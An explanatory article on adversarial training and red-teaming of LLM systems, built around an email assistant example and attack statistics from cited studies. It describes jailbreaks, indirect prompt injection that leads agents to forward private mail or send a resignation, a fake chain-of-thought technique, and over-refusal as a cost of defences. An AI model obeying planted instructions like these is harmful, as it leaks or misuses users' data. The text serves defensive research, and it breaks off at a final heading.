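# Adversarial training and red-teaming of deployed AI systems: what each can and cannot find

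## The two practices and what counts as a new attack

AI developers use adversarial training and red-teaming to prepare their systems for people who will try to make them misbehave. In adversarial training, a developer trains a model, or a filter that guards it, on examples of attacks so that it learns to respond to them safely. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the system under agreed conditions to find its failures. Both practices are difficult because attackers keep inventing new attacks after the training and testing have stopped. Attacks can be new in quite different ways, and how much either practice helps against an attack nobody anticipated depends partly on how it is new.

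### A deployed system and how people attack it

The AI systems covered here run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). A deployed system includes both the model and the instructions, tools and safeguards around it. The running example is an assistant that reads a person's email and can send messages. Its developer has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before everything else in the model's input. One tool fetches emails and adds them to that input. Another sends a message whenever the model outputs a correctly formed command. A filter scans incoming mail for attacks, permissions limit what the assistant may do without asking the user, and logs let staff spot odd activity afterwards.

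An attack that beats the model can still fail against the system. For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a simulated assistant of almost exactly this kind and invited the public to attack it. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, containing 208,095 distinct prompts. About 29,000 of the distinct prompts (roughly 14%) got the model to call the sending tool, but only about 3,000 (about 1.4% of the distinct prompts) also got past the defences around the model.

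Attacks on such an assistant come in three main kinds. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to do something it was trained to refuse. For example, he might ask for a convincing fraudulent email in a bank's name and present the request as a scene from a novel. In a direct prompt injection, the user also types the attack, but he targets the developer's instructions. He might get the assistant to reveal its system prompt, or to write to addresses the developer had ruled out.

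In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a stranger who never interacts directly with the assistant. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the stranger sends the victim, who uses the assistant, an email containing instructions. The user makes an ordinary request for a summary of unread mail, and the fetching tool places the stranger's text in the model's input. If the attack works, the model forwards the user's private emails to the stranger.

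Researchers use these terms differently. Shi and colleagues count a jailbreak as a type of direct prompt injection, whereas *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, and in a prompt injection, a third party works against the user. This distinction is more useful for the email assistant because it identifies who needs protecting.

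Indirect injection works because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Database engineers could fix the underlying cause of SQL injection because a database treats commands and data differently, but a language model has no such boundary to enforce. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues point out that even a perfectly safe model could follow an injected instruction, because the instruction looks legitimate to it. Forwarding an email, for example, is one of the assistant's normal tasks.

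### Where the practices came from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming to the Prussian army's tabletop war game of 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s for groups that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack its classified computer systems, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed applying the practice to AI. In 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice has narrowed, because the military exercise questioned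 a whole plan, including its assumptions, while the AI version mostly looks for flaws in a finished model.

Adversarial training has a shorter and more mathematical history. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that make a classifier give the wrong answer, according to the taxonomy of machine learning attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. With images, the change could be too slight for a person to notice. Researchers responded by repeatedly generating such altered images during training and attaching the correct labels. The training formula relies on a set of permitted attacks, which image researchers could define in advance, for instance by limiting how much each pixel may change. Nobody has an equivalent limit for email, because a stranger may write anything, at any length.

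### The loop that joins them

Developers now use the results of each practice in the other. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this cycle for Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps).

1. Attack. A second language model, which OpenAI trained as an attacker, drafts a malicious email. A simulator runs the agent on it and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions, and the attacker revises the draft and tries again.
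2. Record the failure. In one case the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent, having read a planted email, sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.
3. Turn the failure into training data. The planted email becomes a training scenario in which the right behaviour is to ignore the planted instruction and write the out-of-office reply.
4. Retrain the agent on such scenarios and release the updated version.
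5. Attack the updated version.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) run the same cycle continuously. An attacker model and a group of defender models train at the same time, each side learning from the other's latest behaviour.

The two practices have different purposes, though the loop makes them easy to confuse. Training changes the system, while red-teaming produces information about it. When a red team discovers the resignation attack, the assistant remains as vulnerable as before. The developer decides separately how to respond, and retraining is only one option. The developer could also require the user's confirmation before any message is sent, or follow David C's recommendation to remove the assistant's access to privileged tools while it handles text from outsiders.

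Only another round of attacks can show which attacks fail after retraining, and that round should not reuse the attacks from training. Wallace and colleagues warn that collections of attacks are limited in size, so models quickly overfit to the patterns in them and stay vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2025) compare ordinary evaluation to running existing software tests, and red-teaming to finding bugs and writing new tests for them.

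### Measuring an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of the field, give the classical formula as

ASR = Σ I(Qᵢ) / |D|

where D is the set of test attacks, |D| is their number, and I(Qᵢ) equals 1 if attack Qᵢ succeeds and 0 if it does not. This looks harder to misread than it is. Some researchers count a jailbreak as successful when stock phrases of refusal are missing from the answer, and others ask a second language model to judge. The email assistant is an easier case, because the forbidden message either goes out with the right contents or it doesn't.

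The denominator causes more trouble. Wallace and colleagues count a scenario as lost if at least one attempt on it succeeds, and plot the result against the number of attempts. OpenAI's announcement of the same work, *GPT-Red* (2026), includes a chart of progress across models that instead averages over all single attempts. The two measures can differ greatly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts gets through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better. A success rate therefore needs to come with the attacker's attempt budget, meaning the number of tries or the amount of computing available. Budgets vary enormously. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known automated attack queries the model 512 times at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 times in total, to optimize a string of 20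 tokens.

Results also depend on the attacker's access, which comes at three levels. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate how each change to the text shifts the output. An attacker with scores sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. An attacker with text only sees what any user sees. Shi and colleagues call the middle level "graybox", while Nasr and colleagues count it as "blackbox", so the plain descriptions are safer. A stranger writing to the email assistant may have even less access. Participants in LLMail-Inject could not see the model's output, although the organisers told them which stages each attempt had cleared.

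A static attack set is a fixed list written before anyone knew which system it would test. An adaptive attack is designed or revised against a particular system. Nasr and colleagues argue that only strong adaptive attacks can support a claim of robustness. Static sets also differ a good deal from one another. Fewer than 5% of attacks from existing benchmarks, which mostly fill in a small number of templates, succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically against prompt injection. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their challenge on it, 32% succeeded. Participants had written those attacks against other models, so the higher rate came from more varied attacks and a different task rather than from adaptation to Meta SecAlign.

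A low attack success rate can also be worthless if the system achieves it by refusing legitimate requests. An assistant that refuses to act on any email is safe from injected emails, but it cannot help a user who asks it to send Anna the file she requested this morning. This side effect, in which a defence makes the system refuse or hamper harmless requests, is called over-refusal. Lin and colleagues mention models that refuse to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program. Filters face the same trade-off. The LLMail-Inject organisers set their text classifiers to raise false alarms on fewer than 5% of harmless test items. At that setting, the classifiers caught only 60–68% of attacks, because requests are normal in business email and many attacks resembled them. Wallace and colleagues reward their defender models for finishing the user's task as well as for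 resisting the attack, which is one way to keep a model from learning to do nothing.

### Five degrees of novelty

Suppose the assistant's developer has trained and tested it against only one attack, an email whose sender poses as the user's IT department and tells the assistant to forward recent invoices. A later attack can differ from this one in five ways.

The smallest departure is *new wording*. The sender still poses as the IT department and still wants the invoices, but the sentences are different. A list of banned phrases already fails here because, as David C notes, there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack. For the second phase of their challenge, Abdelnabi and colleagues built a more flexible blocklist that compares each sentence of an email with earlier attacks, and they set its thresholds using machine-generated paraphrases. A model trained on many versions of the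 IT email should handle another. If it doesn't, it has probably learned little more than specific phrases.

The next kind is a *new combination of known techniques*. The sender still poses as IT, but adds formatting that makes the email appear to end and a new request from the user to begin. The developer may have seen both tricks before, but never together. Some defences in LLMail-Inject failed only against such combinations. Abdelnabi and colleagues sort the successful attacks from their second phase into 12 families of technique, which allow 66 pairs and 220 triples. Many of these would make no sense as attacks, but testing each family once on its own covers none of them.

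A *new technique* is a way of constructing an attack that appeared in neither training nor testing. An early version of GPT-Red found one that OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought". The attacker's text imitates the model's written reasoning, so the model treats the planted conclusion as its own. On the email assistant, this would be a message that reads like the assistant's notes to itself. OpenAI reports that the direct form of this attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on the later GPT-5.6 Sol. The technique was no longer new by then, so the second figure measures resistance to a known attack.

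An attack can also arrive by a *new route*. The same invoice demand, word for word, can appear in a calendar invitation, an attachment or a shared document, all of which OpenAI lists among the places where an agent may encounter hostile text. If the assistant's filter scans only the body of emails, it will miss the demand in these places, even if it has often caught it in emails. Some evidence suggests that old techniques still work in new settings. Attacks from LLMail-Inject succeeded 37% of the time on a simplified coding agent and 28–45% of the time on file-management tasks, though these trials changed the task and the tools as well as the route.

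Last, there is a *new kind of harm*. The sender no longer wants the invoices. The email might make the assistant resign on the user's behalf, or, in a case that NIST describes, send copies of the malicious message to everyone in the user's contacts, so that it spreads like a worm. Defences and tests that look for leaking data can miss this completely. The scoring rule that Shi and colleagues formalise counts an attack as successful only if the model produces a command that carries the user's private information out in the correct format. Under that rule a resignation letter scores zero. (They model other goals elsewhere in their evaluation, among them unauthorised payments.)

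These degrees form only a loose order, because wording, combination and technique concern how someone builds the attack, while route and harm can change independently of that and of each other. Telling the degrees apart also takes judgement. Fake chain-of-thought has something in common with two of the 12 families, forged summaries and the imitation of official policies, and someone who defines those families broadly might call it a variant of either. Novelty also depends on what a particular developer has already trained on and tested.

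For this reason, the claim that a defence "generalises to new attacks" means little unless the developer says how new the attacks are. NIST asks developers to test defences against "unforeseen attacks", which is sound advice, but it doesn't specify in what respect the attacks should be unforeseen. The developer of the email assistant could train it on 500 versions of the IT email, test it on 500 others, find that almost none succeed, and announce that the assistant resists attacks it was not trained on. That would be true of new wording, but the test would not show whether the assistant resists the same demand in a calendar invitation.

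## Theory: what adversarial training optimises

When developers train a model on attacks, they also decide, often without saying so, which attacks the training can help with. This is easiest to see in the training formula for image classifiers.

### The min-max objective

In ordinary training, a developer adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers inside it, written θ) to make its average loss as small as possible. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model's output is on input x when the right answer is y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this average. The attacker may add a change δ to each input, provided that δ belongs to a set S of allowed changes, and picks the change that makes the loss largest:

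min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over pairs of inputs and right answers. For images, Mądry and colleagues let S contain every change that shifts each pixel's brightness by at most ε, for instance 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ limit.

The formula is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. If the loss stays small under the worst allowed change, no allowed change can fool the model. This holds however the attacker finds the change, so the guarantee covers attack methods that nobody has invented yet, as long as the changes they produce stay inside S.

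### One training step

A toy filter for the email assistant computes two features of each email, both relative to an average email. The first, x₁, is how strongly the email asks for private information, and the second, x₂, is how closely its wording resembles known attacks. The filter blocks an email if the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero. The weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3. An attack email with features (1, 0.2) scores 1.6, so the filter blocks it. Suppose the attacker can rewrite the email to shift each feature by up to 0.5.

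1. Inner search. The trainer looks for the allowed rewrite with the highest loss. Since both weights are positive, the worst rewrite lowers both features by 0.5, to (0.5, −0.3). The score falls to −0.4 and the email gets through. Under a standard loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), the loss rises from 0.18 to 0.91.
2. Outer update. The trainer moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss on the rewritten email. With a step size of 1, they become about 1.30 and 2.82, and the rewritten email's score rises to −0.20.
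3. Repeat. The trainer searches again, this time against the new weights. After the third update the weights are about 1.83 and 2.50, the rewritten email scores 0.16, and the filter blocks it.

Ordinary training on the original email would have raised both weights. Adversarial training lowered the weight on wording, because the attacker can push the wording feature below zero but can only tone down the request.

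Real networks have far too many parameters for anyone to calculate the worst change directly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This method calculates how each pixel affects the loss, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, pulls back any pixel that has gone over the limit, and repeats. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using seven of these steps per search. It classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly and 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack. Adversarial training therefore made the network only partly robust, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary images, which was 95.2% for the same kind of network after ordinary training.

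### Attacks outside the allowed set

The guarantee depends on three conditions, and each can fail while the other two hold. The attack must stay inside the allowed set, the search must find an attack close to the worst one in that set, and the training data must resemble the inputs the system receives in use.

The toy filter can fail in all three ways. If the attacker can shift each feature by 0.7 instead of 0.5, his email scores about −0.7 and gets past the trained filter. If the trainer's search had only toned down the request, training would have started with an email at (0.5, 0.2), which the untrained filter already blocks, and the first update would have raised the weight on wording instead of lowering it. An attack email unlike the one in training, with features (0.6, −0.6), scores about −0.4 and gets through without any rewriting.

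An image classifier's robustness can drop abruptly outside the set of changes it was trained to withstand. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that limit. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested different kinds of change, all of modest size. Their CIFAR-10 model, trained against ℓ∞ changes, which are capped per pixel, classified 71.0% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between an ℓ∞ change and an ℓ1 change, which limits the total change across all pixels and so allows large changes to a few of them. It fell to 8.7% when the alternative to the ℓ∞ change was a small rotation and shift of the picture.

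Training on both kinds of attack raised these figures considerably, to 61.1% and 65.7%. But an attacker who combined a weaker rotation with weaker pixel noise, the image equivalent of combining known techniques in a new way, lowered the 65.7% to 56.0%.

Some of the conflict between attack types may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove that it is for an artificial task in which each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. Noise spread thinly over all the features can reverse every weak one but not the strong one, so a classifier facing this attack should rely on the strong feature. It should rely on the weak features if the attack is a concentrated change, which can reverse the strong feature but only some of the weak ones. No classifier for this task can average better than chance across the two attacks. They caution that real data are much more complicated.

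In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran a broader test on photographs in 100 classes. They tested models against six attacks held out of training, including elastic warping and artificial fog and snow. A score of 100 means that a model is roughly as robust to an attack as one trained on it.

| ℓ∞ limit in training | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Average score against six held-out attacks |
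|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Mild training helped against attacks the model had not been trained on. Beyond a limit of about 8, the model kept improving against ℓ∞ attacks for a while but got worse against the others, so a developer who tested only with the training attack would have picked one of the worse models. The choice of training attack mattered more than the number of attacks. Training on ℓ2 changes, which are limited by their overall distance from the original image, gave a held-out score of 50.7. Adding ℓ∞ attacks raised it only to 50.9 and took twice the computation.

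Every adversarially trained model in the table still beat the untrained one on held-out attacks, but adversarial training can also make a model less robust to such attacks. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained an existing image classifier and tested it on 18 held-out attacks. Most saved versions from most training runs were less robust to those attacks than the original classifier.

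### Attacks the search misses

Even if an attack lies inside the allowed set, training helps only if the inner search finds it or something similar. Mądry and colleagues tried a fast search that takes a single large step. At larger limits, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples it produced and had no robustness against PGD. PGD itself seems to work well as a search method on images. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, it repeatedly reached similar losses. They conjecture that no other method relying on gradients (calculations of how small changes affect the loss) will do much better, though they cannot exclude rare, isolated attacks that produce a higher loss.

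The outer update lowers the loss on whatever attacks the search finds, so a model can lower that loss by making attacks harder to find without making them rarer. Tramèr and Boneh found this in models trained on handwritten digits. The models learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, and since most pixels in these images are blank, small changes had no effect and the gradient was flat. Larger changes to a few pixels still worked, but following the gradient didn't lead to them. A model trained on three kinds of attack appeared robust to all three until they tried attacks that use no gradients, which cut its accuracy to 52%.

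Designers have also built this flaw into defences, sometimes by accident. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient. They broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits each defence's designers had set. When a defence cleaned up the image with an operation that had no usable gradient, they ran the operation as usual but calculated the gradient as though it had left the image unchanged. When a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

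The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 defence of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted the original claims. They also list signs of a hidden gradient that a developer can check for, such as random guessing finding attacks where gradient search finds none.

### Inputs the data lack

The average in the formula should cover everything the system will encounter, but in practice it covers only a finite training set. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 models on two attack types. The models reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only 61.1% and 65.7% on new images under attack. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the models memorised the training images because they failed to learn features that withstood both attacks.

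Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues think this is the neglected problem in language models (*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, 2026). A model may refuse a harmful request followed by an optimised string, then comply when the same request is in the past tense or another language. These are ordinary ways of writing that happened to be missing from the training data, and nobody needs to search a particular model to find them. Hu and colleagues expect such prompts to work on many models, because developers train their models on much the same text.

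### Why language is harder

All three conditions are harder to meet for text. Researchers nearly always leave the allowed set unlimited, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Restricting it to small edits would not help much, because a small edit can change the meaning completely. For example, deleting "not" from "do not forward this" reverses the instruction.

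The search is also weaker for text. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so gradients are a poor guide to which replacement will work. Rando and colleagues observed in 2025 that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs, often by using personas or long conversations that are hard to express as an optimisation problem.

Scoring is also harder than it is for image classifiers, which are either right or wrong, because the language models that judge harmful answers make mistakes. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, checked some results by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the attacks their automated judge marked as successful might be false positives. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares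 seven models and finds that their robustness ranking depends on the measure of success. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defence contains the same judge that later evaluates it, so it would get a perfect score while letting through everything the judge misses.

They also mention the more hopeful view that jailbreaks might be the simpler problem because the model only has to avoid certain behaviour, whatever the context. That may be true of instructions for making a weapon, but not of forwarding an email, which is harmful only in some contexts.

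### Training on attacks written as text

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, set out a version of the objective for language models. Each harmful request comes with a harmful answer h and a safe answer s. The inner search looks for the attack a that makes h most probable. The outer update then minimises the average of

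−log p(s | a) − log(1 − p(h | a))

where p(s | a) is the probability the model gives to the safe answer after reading the attack. The first term rewards the safe answer and the second penalises the harmful one. A separate term keeps good answers to ordinary requests probable, which guards against over-refusal. The search runs over whatever the chosen attack method can produce. So the allowed set now depends on the developer's choice of attack method.

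The simplest way to apply this is supervised training, in which the developer collects a list of attacks, pairs each with a safe answer, and trains the model to produce those answers. This leaves out the inner search. As *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) points out, the model trains only against attacks already on the list, not against the worst attacks on its current version. The developer assumes that future attacks will resemble the listed ones closely enough for the model to treat them the same way.

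Developers can run the search during training instead, but this takes a lot of computation. Sheshadri and colleagues tested a method called R2D2, which keeps optimising nonsense strings to append to harmful requests. It took about 6,558 times as much computation as training the model to refuse without any attack search. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a theoretical result that training on appended strings of one length protects against strings of quadratically greater length. This is encouraging, but longer strings are only a narrow kind of new attack, and the result gives no reason to expect protection against an email that falsely claims to be from the IT department.

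Reinforcement learning replaces the written safe answer with a reward. The model produces several responses to an attack, a grader scores each one, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model can therefore learn its own way to resist. In self-play, the approach Wallace and colleagues took, the attacker model performs the inner search. Self-play helps against unseen attacks only if the attacker explores widely and the grader detects unfamiliar failures. If the grader scores a harmful response as safe, training will make that response more common.

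### Training on changes inside the model

Some researchers avoid the difficulty of searching through text by attacking the numbers the model computes from it. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and then transforms these lists layer by layer into internal activations. These numbers can change by tiny amounts, so PGD works on them.

In continuous adversarial training, the trainer shifts each token's embedding, usually by at most some distance ε, to make a harmful answer more likely, and trains the model to give the safe answer anyway. The shifted embeddings generally correspond to no real text, so it isn't obvious why this should help against attacks that people type. Fu and Wang offer a partial explanation using a model that solves linear regression problems and is much simpler than a chatbot. They prove an upper limit on its error under attack,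 and this limit falls as the shifts in training get larger.

Latent adversarial training makes the changes deeper in the network. In the version of Casper and colleagues, a training step goes as follows.

1. The model processes an input up to a chosen layer.
2. The trainer searches for a small change to the activations there that makes the final output as wrong as possible.
3. The trainer updates the model so that the output is right despite the change.

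Casper and colleagues make small changes to a model's activations during training, though they aren't worried about attackers who can reach those activations. They reason that deeper layers represent concepts more compactly than text does, so a trainer might trigger a failure there without knowing which input would cause it. Of all these methods, this one is aimed most directly at unforeseen attacks, but it assumes that a new attack will disturb the activations in much the same way as the changes used in training. Their evidence is stronger for images than for text. Compared with standard adversarial training, the improvement in the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to held-out attacks was 68% greater for an image classifier but only 1.1% greater for a text classifier facing attacks written by people.

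Sheshadri and colleagues made the search targeted, so that it looks for changes at four layers at once that push the model towards a specific harmful answer. In training Llama 3 8B, a small open model, they combined this search with embedding attacks. Optimised attack strings succeeded 19.7% of the time on the original model, 3.9% after refusal training alone and 0.9% after the combined training. The combined training took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, and the researchers could still jailbreak the resulting model by hand.

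Refusal-feature training skips the search. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) take a model's average activations on a set of harmful requests and subtract its average activations on harmless ones. They call the resulting direction the refusal feature. Whenever the model processes a harmful request during training, they replace the part of its activations along this direction with the average for harmless requests. This removes the model's most obvious signal that the request is harmful, so the model has to learn to refuse without it.

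This method assumes that attacks work by suppressing the refusal feature. Yu and colleagues found good evidence for that in four existing kinds of jailbreak on three models. All four shifted activations in the expected direction, and restoring the feature made the attacks largely ineffective. But these were known attacks on models without the defence, and an attacker facing the trained model has a reason to look for another mechanism. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) objects that methods built on fixed harmful answers or fixed pairs of requests produce attacks that lack the variety of real jailbreaks. Training against suppression of the refusal feature also seems a poor fit for indirect prompt injection, because a planted instruction that looks legitimate may barely activate that feature.

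Hu and colleagues tested whether better searching can make up for missing data, again on Llama 3 8B. After continuous adversarial training, optimised strings succeeded on 4% of harmful requests, and many random variations of the same request succeeded on none. Natural-sounding prompts, which a second language model generated to fit a given harmful answer, succeeded on 88% of requests, and on 94% after latent adversarial training. After training only on such natural prompts, with no embedding attacks, natural prompts succeeded on 23% and random variations on 88%. When they combined the two methods, at least one of the attacks they tried succeeded on 36% of requests, compared with 77% for *MixAT* (2025), an earlier method that mixes text attacks with embedding attacks.

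So neither a stronger search nor more data made up for the lack of the other. The 36% is less informative about unseen attacks, because Hu and colleagues used the same generator to write natural prompts for training and testing. Their combined method also made the model less useful, reducing its compliance with harmless requests that sound alarming from 66% to 46%.

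## Theory: what a red-team result can prove

Developers judge adversarial training by attacking the trained system, which can prove that the system has a flaw but not that it has none. If a red team gets the email assistant to forward the user's invoices to a stranger, and can do it again, the assistant has that flaw no matter how many other attacks fail. If 500 attacks fail, the developer has learned only that attacks like those rarely succeed, and the next one may still work.

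Even a reported success needs checking before it proves anything. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing program that reported a large number of successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Scorers that look for strings associated with a successful attack catch about 90% of real successes, but they also flag about 30% of harmless answers. If 100 of 10,000 attempts succeed, such a scorer flags 90 of them and 2,970 of the failures, so only about 3% of its reported successes are real. Rerunning the attacks with the same scorer would repeat the mistake, so someone has to look at what the system did.

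### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attacks in a test then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes such a clean result unlikely, so a clean result is evidence against a high p. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound:

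(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all 520, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/520), which is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that.

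A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 0.999⁵²⁰ chance of passing the same test, or about 59%. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. Kaur calculates the chance of a clean result for a range of failure rates and test sizes:

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
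| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, which is usually enough to expose a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts but not one that fails once in 10,000.

The same calculation applies to recent results on agents. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on a browser agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. The upper bound is therefore 2.3%, or about one scenario in 44. The strength of this result depends on how hard the attacker tried in each scenario. In a browser test of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per scenario. A 2.3% limit on the share of scenarios in which such an attacker succeeds is a much stronger result than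 a 2.3% limit on the success rate of single attempts.

### Many attempts

Rare failures matter because deployed systems face so many attempts. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A system that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 99.3% in 5,000. So a system that would probably pass the 520-prompt test would almost certainly fail at least once in 5,000 attacks. The risk also accumulates in ordinary use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer produces one a day on average if it receives a million queries a day.

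They also measured how much a single try can miss by sending 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B chose the most probable token at each step, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

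The formula also applies to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved. The judge can't have erred that often on Olmo's answers, or the 17.9% would have been higher, but some of the increase for the other models may be false alarms.

The formula also assumes that p is the same everywhere, and it can be badly wrong when p is an average. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives success rates for prompt injections against a coding agent, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives others from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The formula's predictions in the table use the success rate at one attempt as p.

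| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Coding, with extended reasoning | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Coding, standard | 0.7% | 200 | 75% | 17.5% |

The attacker in the coding tests could learn from its failures and still did far worse than the formula predicts, probably because a few scenarios account for most of the risk. If attacks succeed 4% of the time in 17.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate is 0.7%. An attacker with 200 attempts would then succeed in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others. When attempts are independent, putting an average rate into the formula can overstate the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds, but not understate it. An attacker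 who learns could in principle exceed the formula's prediction.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore give each harmful request its own success probability. They assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of requests that an attacker gets through within N attempts is then approximately

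1 − c·N^(−α)

where c depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have a success probability near zero, so extra attempts help slowly. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

Other researchers have found that the curve doesn't always fit. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many never succeeded in 100, and no single Beta distribution fit this pattern. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow one fixed power law as attempts increase, and that the small number of test prompts limits most fits. It seems reasonable to extrapolate from 100 attempts to 1,000, but much riskier to extrapolate to a million.

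### How much a clean result should change a belief

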